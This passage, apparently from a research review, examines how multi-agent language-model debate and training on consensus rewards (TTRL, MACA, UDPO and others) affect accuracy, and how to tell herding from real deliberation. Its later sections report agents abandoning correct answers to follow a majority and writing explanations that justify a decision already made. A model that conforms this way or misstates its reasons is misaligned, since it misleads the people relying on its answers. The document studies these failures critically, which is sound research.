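Outside mathematics, discussion added little. On four tests that included common-sense and medical questions, the model trained on mathematics scored 73.8% after debate, compared with 70.7% for the model that had learned only to solve problems. But its vote before the debate had already scored 73.6%. When the agents summarized news articles, their summaries matched the reference summaries less closely after each round.

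In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) divided the work between three "generators", which answer first, and three "critics", which revise. They scored each critic by subtracting the generators' average correctness on the same problem from the critic's own, so a right answer gains more when all the generators failed than when most of them succeeded. The amount subtracted is the same for every answer the critic might give to that problem, so it affects how noisy the updates are but not their average direction, and adds no incentive to correct the generators. The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 39.9% to 41.9% on five mathematics tests. In the same debate protocol, a model that had trained alone on much more data reached 44.3%.

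*Learning to Deliberate* has agents explicitly choose in each round whether to persist with an answer, refine it or concede to another agent. It reports an average gain of 4–5 points over earlier multi-agent methods on six reasoning tests.

### One reward for a divided task

MAGRPO (multi-agent GRPO), developed by Liu and colleagues at Northeastern University, runs the agents several times on the same task. It updates every agent in a run using the same advantage, which is the run's joint reward minus the average over all runs. Unlike ordinary GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation, cap the updates or penalize distance from the original model.

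In the coding experiment, one agent with 3 billion parameters wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without seeing each other's work. The joint reward rose in stages. The program first had to contain both functions, then follow Python's syntax, then pass tests, and it earned a bonus if the main function used the helper. The researchers used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, and CoopHumanEval, their own selection of problems that are easier to divide. The table shows the share of tests passed:

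| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| The same model after training | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Two untrained agents, no discussion | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Two untrained agents, one round of discussion | 41.2% | 41.9% |
| Two agents trained with MAGRPO, one attempt | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Two agents trained with MAGRPO, revising after error reports | 68.4% | 75.0% |

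A shared reward taught the agents to produce parts that fit together. On divisible problems, they also passed more tests than a single model with about as many parameters as the two combined. These results are not evidence about debate, because the trained agents coordinated on the first attempt without exchanging messages and responded in later attempts to error reports from outside tools. One round of discussion hardly helped the untrained pair, partly because each agent adapted to code that the other was changing at the same time.

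The bonus for using the helper also overstates cooperation. The program received it far more often after training, but the main agent frequently added only a backup or minor changes to the helper's work. The writing experiments are even harder to interpret. For summaries, the trained agents reached 94.5% of the possible reward, compared with 23.2% for the untrained pair, but that reward does not depend on the original post.

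A shared reward also becomes noisier as the group grows, because each agent's score includes everyone else's luck. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared the shared reward with an estimate of what the group would lose without a given agent. Before training, the noise in this estimate was 0.41 times that of the shared reward in a group of three and 0.09 times in a group of nine. The lower noise brought no benefit in the group of three, where agents trained on the shared reward improved by 4.6 points on 1,319 test problems, at least as much as those trained on the alternatives.

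### What small models and arithmetic leave untested

All the language models in these experiments were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Training helped partly by fixing basic failures, such as inventing a verifier score or losing a correct count. Larger models make fewer such errors, and they rarely give wrong first answers on grade-school arithmetic, so the agents have little to discuss. Park and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

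Most of the agents also met only partners that had gone through similar training. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) trained agents to debate GSM8K problems and then gave them unfamiliar partners. They compared ordinary PPO with a modified version in which each agent also practices against an imaginary partner that tries to lower the agent's reward while staying close to the real partner's behavior. When a 0.6-billion-parameter model debated a 4-billion-parameter one, both ended with the correct answer on 71.0% of problems after ordinary training and 84.8% after the modified version. The other five pairings gained between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Training together can thus teach agents to work with particular partners rather than to discuss well in general.

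Mathematics problems are unusual because every agent receives all the information it needs and could in principle find the answer alone. A correct solution is also often easy to recognize. The task is harder when agents know different facts, because none can answer well until the others share what they know. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, showed each agent only part of a table of ratings and asked the group to find the best option. They rewarded messages that gave teammates useful evidence. Across seven unfamiliar tasks, their models had a higher total score than models trained only on the group's final outcome.

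Rewarding agents for a shared outcome can teach them to ask questions. In *TeamGym* (2026), a coordinating agent and the participants it questions hold different information and receive the same reward. Training two 7-billion-parameter models together raised their score on problems based on legal contracts from 12.0% to 22.4%. After 20 updates, the coordinator questioned every participant on every problem. Asking everyone is sensible when each participant holds a missing fact, but it does not require the coordinator to judge whom to ask.

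The correctness rewards in these experiments also require a way to check answers, such as gold labels, program tests or a verifier trained on labeled solutions. Many questions that people would like a group of agents to discuss have none of these.

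## Training agents on their own consensus

When a question has no gold label, the agents' most frequent answer can serve as the label. The simplest version of this majority-vote reward involves no discussion among the agents.

### Voting instead of checking

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without using the correct answers. In their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model writes 64 independent answers to a question, and the most frequent one becomes the label. The program then picks 32 of these answers, gives a reward of 1 to each that matches the label and 0 to the rest, and updates the model with GRPO. The program repeats the vote whenever it returns to the question, so the label can change as the model learns.

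Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. On MATH500, its learning curve closely followed that of a copy trained on the same questions with gold labels. Its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, graduate-level science questions with four options each, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

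On problems from the AMC, an easier American competition, Zuo and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers after training were on average more than 20 points more accurate than its initial majority vote among 16 answers. Some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right during training, because if training had only made the initial majority answers more likely, single answers could at best have matched that vote's accuracy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can instead gain votes from round to round because training keeps rewarding it.

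The results by difficulty suggest that the same small model did not only learn mathematics. Level 1 contains the easiest problems in MATH500:

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens per response before | Tokens per response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 | 784 |
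| 5 | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 |

The untrained model did worse on level 1, the easiest problems, than on levels 2 to 4, whereas a model that lacked mathematical knowledge would do best on the easiest problems. It also wrote its longest responses on level 1, and many responses probably reached the 3,072-token limit without giving a readable answer. If so, learning to finish would explain part of the gain. Better evidence comes from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 32,768-token limit, which improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, a difference of about five problems.

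Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used votes for preference learning. Their method, ScPO, has the model write eight responses to each problem. It then pairs a response that has the most frequent answer with one that has the least frequent answer, and trains the model to prefer the first. A clear vote gives the pair more weight:

weight = (votes for the preferred answer − votes for the other answer) / number of responses

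If three answers receive five, two and one votes, the weight is (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5. The program drops problems on which no answer gets enough votes. A stricter threshold makes the labels more reliable but leaves fewer problems. On MATH, the collection of competition problems from which MATH500 is drawn, raising the threshold from 10% to 70% of the votes widened the accuracy gap between preferred and dispreferred responses from 18 to 68 points. It also cut the number of pairs from 6,700 to fewer than 700. Training worked best with a threshold of 50%. The filter removes the problems on which the model's answers vary most, so the model gets little practice on hard questions.

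Two rounds of this training raised the accuracy of Llama-3 8B on GSM8K from 41.2% to 63.9%, compared with 64.3% for similar training with gold labels. On MATH, accuracy rose from 14.5% to 19.7%, compared with 20.3% with gold labels. But the second round helped only single answers. On MATH, it raised their accuracy from 17.4% to 19.7% but lowered the accuracy of an eight-answer vote from 25.7% to 24.6%. The responses had become more alike, which left fewer errors for a vote to correct. Dissenting responses also became harder to find, so the researchers had to sample extra ones with more randomness.

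### Taking the label from a debate

Samanta and colleagues replaced the vote among independent answers with a vote after a debate. In their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), three copies of one model debate for two rounds. The program then sorts the three final responses into those that support the second round's majority answer and those that dissent from it. If all three answers differ, the program chooses one at random to serve as the majority.

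In one of the paper's examples, a car uses 4 gallons of gas for 100 miles and has a 12-gallon tank, so it can travel 300 miles on a full tank. Two agents answered 48 and the third answered 300, and 48 was still the majority answer after the second round. MACA then treats responses that reach 48 as supporting and those that reach 300 as dissenting. The majority is wrong in a minority of cases. Across 742 problems, responses that agreed with the majority were right 68.0% of the time, and those that disagreed were right 28.1% of the time. Sorting responses by the probability the model assigned them worked less well, with accuracies of 51.5% for the more probable responses and 33.2% for the less probable ones.

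The researchers tried four ways of training on this split:

| Objective | What training does |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Makes supporting responses more likely and ignores dissenting ones |
| GRPO | Samples new responses and gives 1 to each one that matches the debate's majority answer |
| DPO | Makes supporting responses more likely relative to dissenting responses to the same question |
| KTO | Favors supporting over dissenting responses without pairing them, and balances the weight of the two groups |

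The training prompts include the other agents' first responses, so the model is trained for the second round of a debate. The labels stay fixed during training, unlike in TTRL, but the researchers can run new debates with the trained model and repeat the process.

They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,500 training questions and 500 test questions from each dataset. To save memory, they stored each weight in 4 bits, and they limited every response to 256 tokens, which is about 200 words. The table shows the accuracy of the majority answer after a debate on MATH, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds:

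| Model | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 32.4% | 37.1% | 39.0% | 46.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3B | 37.8% | 35.3% | 48.3% | 52.9% | 51.9% |
| Phi-4B | 44.4% | 45.5% | 49.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama-8B | 32.8% | 34.1% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 59.7% |

Imitation barely helped, and preference learning worked best for three of the four models. Llama-8B improved the most, from 32.8% to 59.7%. Nearly all the improvement came from the first cycle of debate and training. In a separate series of runs, Llama-8B scored 58.2% after one cycle, 60.4% after two and 59.8% after three.

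Samanta and colleagues then repeated the training with gold labels. With DPO, Llama-8B reached 61.8% on MATH with gold labels and 60.8% with majority labels. On GSM8K, it reached 81.6% with gold labels and 83.0% with majority labels. With 500 test questions, differences of this size could be due to chance. The paper's text labels the model in this comparison Llama-3B, but the table's header and the figures in the appendix show that it was Llama-8B. For Llama-3B, KTO training with gold labels lowered accuracy on MATH from 37.8% to 15.8%, while majority labels raised it to 51.8%. Correct labels can hardly be worse than partly wrong ones, so this result suggests that the training was unstable.

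MACA also did better than simplified versions of TTRL and ScPO. On questions that a single agent answered alone, MACA with DPO beat the ScPO version in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and the TTRL version in six. On GSM8K, the TTRL version lowered Llama-8B's accuracy from 67.8% to 54.3%, while the ScPO version raised it to 80.7% and MACA to 86.0%. However, both simplified versions took their labels from a vote among the three answers in the debate's first round, whereas the original TTRL used 64 answers and the original ScPO used eight. The simplified ScPO also left out the weighting by votes. The comparison therefore shows that labels from a debate, together with debate prompts, are better than labels from a vote among three answers, but not that they would beat labels from a vote among 64.

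Samanta and colleagues also tested the effect of the debate prompts. When they left the other agents' responses out of the training prompts, Llama-8B's average accuracy per agent on MATH rose only from 49.9% in the first round to 51.5% in the second. With those responses included, it rose from 46.4% to 57.8%. Training on debate prompts thus made the first answers slightly worse but the discussion much more useful. Phi-4B's agents, however, lost accuracy between rounds even after training on debate prompts. It is unclear from Llama-8B's gain how its agents used one another's responses, because joining a majority that is usually right would also raise their accuracy.

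### Better reasoning or finished answers

The 256-token limit on responses makes all these gains hard to interpret. A response cut off by the limit has no final answer, so it can't match the majority and usually counts as dissenting. Training against dissenting responses therefore teaches the model to finish within the limit, along with anything else it learns. Training with gold labels has the same effect, which could be one reason both kinds of label gave similar results.

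After DPO training, the share of Qwen-2B's GSM8K debates that ended in unanimity rose from 13.4% to 43.4%, and the share in which no two agents agreed fell from 45.6% to 19.8%. Samanta and colleagues see this as a move toward genuine consensus. But the share of responses without a readable answer also fell, from 13.8% (11% in an appendix) to 0.6%. This may have contributed to the rise in agreement, since an agent that gives no answer can't agree with another.

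One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to separate the effect of better reasoning from that of finishing within the token limit. Two cyclists start 45 miles apart and ride toward each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour. The untrained model set up a wrong equation, flagged the result as nonsensical and ran out of tokens while trying another approach. The trained model gave a correct solution in a few lines. Its reasoning was better, but the untrained model might also have reached the answer with a higher token limit.

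Tests with a higher limit give a clearer picture. With 2,048 tokens, the researchers observed no cut-off responses. The table compares the accuracy of sampled answers under both limits, for models that had trained on short debates:

| Model and test | Untrained, 256 tokens | Trained, 256 tokens | Untrained, 2,048 tokens | Trained, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 11.6% | 26.8% | 38.9% | 45.2% |
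| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 25.9% | 52.7% | 48.9% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3B, MathQA | 29.1% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 60.8% |

On MATH, lifting the limit without training helped Qwen-2B more than training under the limit did. With the limit lifted, the gain from training fell from 15.2 to 6.3 points. Most of the gain remained on GSM8K and on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. Training therefore improved more than the length of the responses, but the size of that improvement varied widely across the three datasets.

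In another test, Llama-3B trained on all three datasets together. With 256 tokens, this training raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 69.6% to 80.4%. With 512 tokens, the GSM8K gain disappeared (76.8% untrained, 76.6% trained), and the gain on MATH shrank from 21.2 points to 6.4. Qwen-2B kept its gains at 512 tokens, perhaps because a weaker model has more left to learn on these problems.

The result on GPQA is the least convincing. Samanta and colleagues present a gain of 16.3 points as evidence that training on mathematics carries over to science. But the untrained Qwen-2B scored only 0.4%, where guessing would give 25%, so it must usually have failed to give a readable answer. After training, it scored 16.7%, which is still below guessing. With 512 tokens, training raised Qwen-2B from 12.5% to 23.7% and Llama-3B from 9.2% to 23.7%, but these scores are also below guessing and don't show that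 either model can answer the questions.

A response can also be complete but unreadable to the scoring program, which accepts only answers in a prescribed box. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen-2B improved from 3.8% to 63.4%. Rescoring with a more lenient program, which also accepted phrases such as "The answer is A", showed that 38.2 of these 59.6 points came from better formatting. Llama-3B's results on MathQA are better evidence of improved reasoning, because formatting accounted for only 3 points and the gain without a tight limit was 15 points.

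The researchers estimate that 69–100% of the gains came from better reasoning. For Qwen-2B on MATH, they attribute none of the gain to finishing more answers. This conflicts with their other results, because 82.8% of the untrained model's responses had hit the length limit, and doubling the limit raised its score from 10.4% to 32.8%. They did not report tests with a higher limit for Llama-8B, so it is unknown how much of its rise from 32.8% to 59.7% would remain. Llama-8B's untrained score is also suspiciously low, since the smaller Llama-3B reached 37.8% in the same test.

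### Debate labels with room to answer

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, also trained models on the consensus of a debate, but allowed 1,536 tokens per response. Their aim was a single model that performs as well as a group. The debate ends when all agents agree or after a maximum number of rounds, when a majority vote decides. A model then trains with GRPO and receives a reward with three parts:

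reward = 2 × (1 if the answer matches the consensus, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (1 if the format is right, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

A correctly formatted response of 120 tokens earns 2.68 if it matches the consensus and 0.68 if it doesn't. The second and third parts directly reward good formatting and brevity, whereas in MACA these can improve as a side effect. Agreement with the consensus still counts most, because the other two parts together can't exceed 1.

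The researchers evaluated the trained models on GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K:

| Model | One untrained model | Debate among three agents | One trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61.8% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.6% | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |

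The average gain over the untrained model was 8.9 points, and every trained model did slightly better alone than three untrained agents did in a debate. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On GSM8K, the average gain was about 3 points, but Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 88.3%. Srivastava and colleagues found that its training examples contained too many shortcuts, which led to errors on easier problems.

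GRPO worked better than DPO here, the reverse of most of MACA's results. After the same number of steps, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 74.7% on GSM-Plus with GRPO, 69.9% with DPO and 67.9% with imitation. The two sets of experiments used different models, rewards and token limits, so it's still unclear whether GRPO or DPO is better for learning from a consensus. Imitating the consensus was the weakest method in both.

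The debate's contribution is also unclear. Qwen-2.5-1.5B reached 51.6% accuracy when trained only on problems the agents had debated, and 55.9% when the training data also included problems on which they had agreed at once, without debate. A second cycle of debate and training added at most 0.8 points and often lowered accuracy; the smallest model lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus.

The quality of the labels depends on how the agents debate. With the prompt from Du and colleagues, agents often dropped a correct answer and copied a wrong one that another agent had stated confidently. Srivastava and colleagues instead told agents to look for errors in every solution, including their own, and to explain why they defended or changed an answer. On GSM-Plus, this reduced the rate at which agents switched to a wrong answer without new reasoning, from 0.28 to 0.13, before any training.

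### Paying for early agreement

The methods above use the consensus in place of a gold label. In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had gold labels and also rewarded agreement. They started from the observation that, in debates before training, groups that ended with a wrong answer had usually disagreed more. On GSM8K, the group's final uncertainty, measured from 0 to 1, averaged 0.67 for wrong answers and 0.09 for right ones.

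Their method, uncertainty-driven policy optimization (UDPO), adds up four rewards. One is for stability, and it falls whenever an agent changes its answer. Another is for agreement between agents. A third is for a confident final result, which means that the last answers are uniform and that removing any one agent would not change the outcome. The fourth is a correctness reward for the group's majority answer. The agreement reward averages over all rounds:

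agreement reward = 1 − average share of pairs of agents that disagree

Suppose five agents initially split three to two, so that 6 of the 10 pairs disagree, and then have five rounds of discussion. If the two dissenters switch in the first round of discussion and everyone agrees from then on, the agreement reward is 1 − 0.6/6 = 0.9. If they switch only in the last round, it is 1 − (5 × 0.6)/6 = 0.5. A group that agrees throughout receives the full reward of 1.

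The stability reward also favors that group, because it treats correcting a mistake like any other change of answer. Agents that always answer A would receive the maximum reward for stability, agreement and confidence, and would lose only the correctness reward when A is wrong. UDPO weights those first three rewards more heavily for agents that were more uncertain during a warm-up phase. An agent that often dissents therefore has the most to gain from conforming, even if its dissent is justified.

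Tang and colleagues reported large gains for groups of five agents:

| Test | Untrained debate | After UDPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 92.3% |
| TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) | 71.8% | 88.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.4% | 91.5% |

On GSM8K, accuracy was 88.2% without the agreement reward, 86.5% without the stability reward and 84.8% without the confidence reward. Adding the agreement reward to the other three raised accuracy by about four points.

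The starting accuracy is surprisingly low for models such as Llama-4-Scout and Phi-4. In experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B solved 84.1% of GSM8K problems alone and without further training, and Qwen-2.5-14B solved 92.8%. Part of UDPO's gain may therefore come from repairing a debate procedure that had made the agents worse. The comparison also lacks a group trained on the correctness reward alone, so the four-point difference shows only that agreement helped alongside rewards for stability and confidence, and most of the 24-point gain could have come from the gold labels.

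## Herding, and how to tell it from deliberation

An agent that joins a majority may be responding to evidence rather than herding. The other agents' answers are evidence if they were reached independently and are usually right. In the earlier example, three agents are each right 60% of the time. When one agent disagrees with two independent voters, it is right in 40% of cases, so switching to their answer raises its accuracy in those cases to 60%. But if one of the two had copied the other, there would be one independent answer on each side, and switching would gain nothing.

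An agent that treats a majority as evidence gives less weight to voters that are unreliable or that copied one another, while one that simply follows the majority switches to its answer regardless. A consensus reward is the same for both agents, so it gives them no reason to check where the majority came from.

Language models respond to signs of reliability. In one experiment in *Who Convinced Whom?*, each model chose between its own earlier answer and a disagreeing agent's. The prompt described the other agent as a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record. Changing the track record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that the model chose the other agent's answer by between 1.8 and 6.7, depending on the model. Changing the agent's status multiplied those odds by at most 2.2. However, an ordinary debate prompt contains no track records and no indication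 of whether the other agents share a mistake.

### How sensible decisions lead to a cascade

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how a group can agree on a wrong answer even when every member treats the others' choices purely as evidence. In its model, people choose between two options one after another. Each person has a private signal that points to the better option with probability *p*, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

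Suppose that agents answer a question in turn, that A is correct and that *p* is 0.6. The first agent gives the answer its signal points to, so the second agent can infer that signal. If the second agent's own signal agrees, it gives the same answer. If not, it tosses a coin. There are three possible results:

| First two answers | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both A (correct) | 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) | 0.48 |
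| Both B (wrong) | 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) | 0.28 |
| One of each | 0.6 × 0.4/2 + 0.4 × 0.6/2 | 0.24 |

If the first two agents both answer A, the third should answer A too, even if its own signal points to B. Two A's in a row have a probability of 0.48 if A is correct and 0.28 if B is. A signal for B has a probability of 0.4 if A is correct and 0.6 if B is. Multiplying these gives 0.192 for A and 0.168 for B, so A is still the better choice, with a probability of 53%. But since the third agent answers A whatever its signal, the fourth agent learns nothing from its answer. The fourth agent and every agent after it are therefore in the same position as the third. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

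If the first two agents disagree, their answers cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. The probability that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28), or about 37%. Adding more agents hardly helps, because a cascade almost always starts within the first ten. A long line of agents settles on the right answer 63% of the time, slightly less often than three independent voters (64.8%) and far less often than 101 independent voters (about 98%).

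The cascade depends on agents seeing others' choices without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if later people could see earlier people's signals, a long enough run of contrary signals would change the group's behavior. Debate helps prevent cascades because agents give their first answers before reading anyone else's, and they share their reasoning. But an agent that gives in and then writes an argument for the majority's answer adds no new evidence, and the next reader can't tell that argument from an independent judgment.

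A group can also drift toward a shared bias when all its members speak at once. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses a model from physics to predict that a small initial bias will take over a group once conformity passes a threshold set by the size of the bias and the randomness of the answers. Experiments with untrained language models fitted this prediction, though the change was more gradual when the agents differed from one another.

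### Majorities kept, lost and corrected

The simplest way to see what a debate did is to compare the majority answer before and after it. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, sort debates into four cells. In their worked example, three copies of the model GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects:

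| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial majority right | 146 (preserved) | 6 (collapse) | 152 |
| Initial majority wrong | 5 (correction) | 43 (unrepaired) | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The debate changed the outcome of 11 questions, but accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5% because six changed for the worse and five for the better.

Two models can also revise their answers about equally often with very different results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B had revision rates of 0.705 and 0.726, but Sonnet lost 2.15% of its correct majorities and Llama lost 8.46%. Among six Qwen models, the losses ranged from 5% to 48%.

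Across 6,925 debates, Li and colleagues counted 253 collapses. Keeping every group's initial majority answer would have prevented 251 of them but lost 804 corrections, leaving 553 fewer right answers. Stopping debates to prevent herding can thus do more harm than good. The researchers also trained a rule to stop only the riskiest debates, choosing its settings for the best balance of collapses and corrections. In tests on models left out of its training, the rule never stopped a debate.

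The four cells don't measure herding itself, however. If every agent adopted the initial majority's answer, every debate would count as preserved or unrepaired. Detecting conformity requires data on individual agents and on what each would have done without the others.

### Second thoughts or peer influence

An agent may change its answer just because it is asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu et al., 2026) separated such changes from those caused by peer influence. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. For 1,040 questions on which they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, starting each time from its own first answer: seeing no other answers, seeing only the others' answers, or seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

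With no other answers in view, agents still changed their own in 37% of the 5,200 cases. The researchers set these cases aside. Of the remaining 3,277, agents adopted another agent's answer in 960 cases (29.3%) after seeing only the bare answers. In another 487 cases, they held out against the bare answers but gave in after reading the reasoning:

| When the agent changed | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
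|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without seeing other agents | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| After seeing their answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after seeing their reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents that gave in only after reading the reasoning went wrong slightly more often than they went right. This comparison is unfair to them, though, because many wrong agents had no correct agent to learn from. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that could have improved with agents that could have gone wrong, and adjusted for how many others shared the agent's first answer. When agents saw only each other's answers, 33.1% of the wrong agents adopted the right answer and 24.4% of the right agents adopted a wrong one. When they also saw the reasoning, the figures were 40.4% and 32.1%. Reasoning increased both kinds of switch by about the same amount, so it made agents more willing to change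 their answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The number of agents behind an answer had a large effect. The researchers also constructed sets of four peer answers, varying how many were correct. Accuracy was 5.6% when none of the four was correct, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Discussion improved the majority vote's accuracy no more than having agents reconsider alone. The majority was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions at first, and accuracy rose to 77.35% both when agents reconsidered alone and when they read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion made 107 majority answers right and 107 wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

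The rate of spontaneous changes depends heavily on the model and the prompt. On the same test, it was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. On another test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked simply to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Without this control, researchers could count most of these changes as conformity. But Li and colleagues found that reasoning models ended with more correct answers after debating than after revising privately, so discussion sometimes helps.

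### More agreement, few independent opinions

*Who Convinced Whom?* used a similar control over several rounds. Three copies of a model either debated or reconsidered their own answers for the same number of rounds. The table shows results in percentage points for multiple-choice questions with known answers:

| Model | Accuracy: debate compared with the initial vote | Unanimous wrong answers: debate compared with reconsidering alone |
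|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 (could be chance) | +7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 | +3.6 |

Debate made groups slightly more accurate, but it also made them unanimously wrong more often. Anyone who treats a unanimous answer as safe would accept more wrong answers after a debate than if the agents had worked alone.

In longer debates, 94–99% of the groups that initially disagreed were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with about 36% of the groups whose members worked alone. The researchers converted the correlation between the agents' errors into a number of independent voters, using the formula from Liu and colleagues' bound. Three debating agents counted as 1.02–1.07 voters, and three agents working alone as 1.70–2.10. When the figure is near one, a vote at the end adds almost nothing. Such a figure doesn't prove herding, because a group that reasoned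 its way to the right answer would also be unanimous. But accuracy rose by only about one point in the shorter debates, so good reasoning is unlikely to explain most of the agreement.

Larger groups of small models did no better. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a model debate difficult arithmetic and science questions, using three different models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one control, agents revised their own answers alone. In the other, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text in the prompt was enough to change their answers. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone and was no more accurate. In the worst case, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time, and conformity was already high when each agent read only two others.

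Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that on up to 32.3% of problems, at least one agent had a correct answer that lost the final vote. They attribute this to conformity. But some of these losses would occur in any vote, because a correct answer that only one of ten agents gives will usually lose.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) used logic puzzles to compare agents that began in the majority with agents that began in the minority. Agents that started in a correct majority finished correct more than 97% of the time. Agents that faced an incorrect majority did worse, and strong and weak models differed most clearly in that case. Small groups that are mostly right can therefore appear to deliberate well until the majority is wrong.

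### Persuaded or merely compliant

The text of a debate is a poor guide to why an agent changed its answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* tested this by making agents answer right after they read the others' messages, before they could write any reasoning. Among the Qwen agents that changed their answer in a debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answer while working alone. The other two models showed the same pattern, Llama with 52.4% and 35.4%, and Gemma with 48.5% and 12.6%.

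The explanation such an agent then writes is therefore often a justification for a decision it has already made. The agent may still have considered the others' reasons, because a model can process an argument while reading it. When the researchers removed the final answers from the messages and left only the reasoning, the odds that Qwen would adopt the other answer rose by a factor of 3.7. Answers without reasoning raised them by a factor of 1.8. The content of the argument thus mattered, but so did its stated source, which would not affect an agent that weighed only the reasons. In all three models, presenting another agent's text, word for word, as the model's own earlier response at least doubled the odds that the model would choose the answer in that text.

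*Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for signs of disagreement inside the model. It uses questions that require an intermediate fact and checks whether an agent that gave in to the majority still represents the fact behind its original answer. All four models did when the agent's earlier answer was hidden from its prompt, though a model can represent a fact without believing the answer that depends on it. Hiding the earlier answer also made one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, give in 89% of the time instead of 8%, so agents may hold their position partly because they can see that they took it.

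Expressions of agreement also don't show that anyone has changed position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of recent models discuss political and social questions that have no correct answer. With instructions to be friendly, 71–96% of replies expressed strong agreement, compared with 10–19% when the instructions were hostile. But agents' final answers matched their initial ones in 92–97% of comparisons. A reward based on what agents write about one another would therefore mostly measure tone.

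Another approach is to check whether agents that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but explain its effect in three incompatible ways. They compare only agents that voted for the winning answer, splitting each agent's explanation into steps and matching each step to the most similar one in another agent's explanation. One program flags contradictions, and another scores how similar the matched steps are in meaning.

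In debates among three agents on two sets of medical questions, contradictions fell from 10.4% to 3.5% of matched steps on one set and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the other. Similarity also fell slightly, from 0.801 to 0.787 and from 0.801 to 0.769, although it should have risen as contradictions fell. Wang and Yang conclude that debate removes visible conflict without making the agents' reasoning more similar.

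The evidence that contradictions are less common after debate is weak. About 15% of questions dropped out of the comparison because no two agents agreed after the debate, and these were probably the harder ones. When Wang and Yang assumed the worst about the missing questions, contradictions were more common after debate than in an independent vote. Even then, their combined alignment score remained lower after debate.

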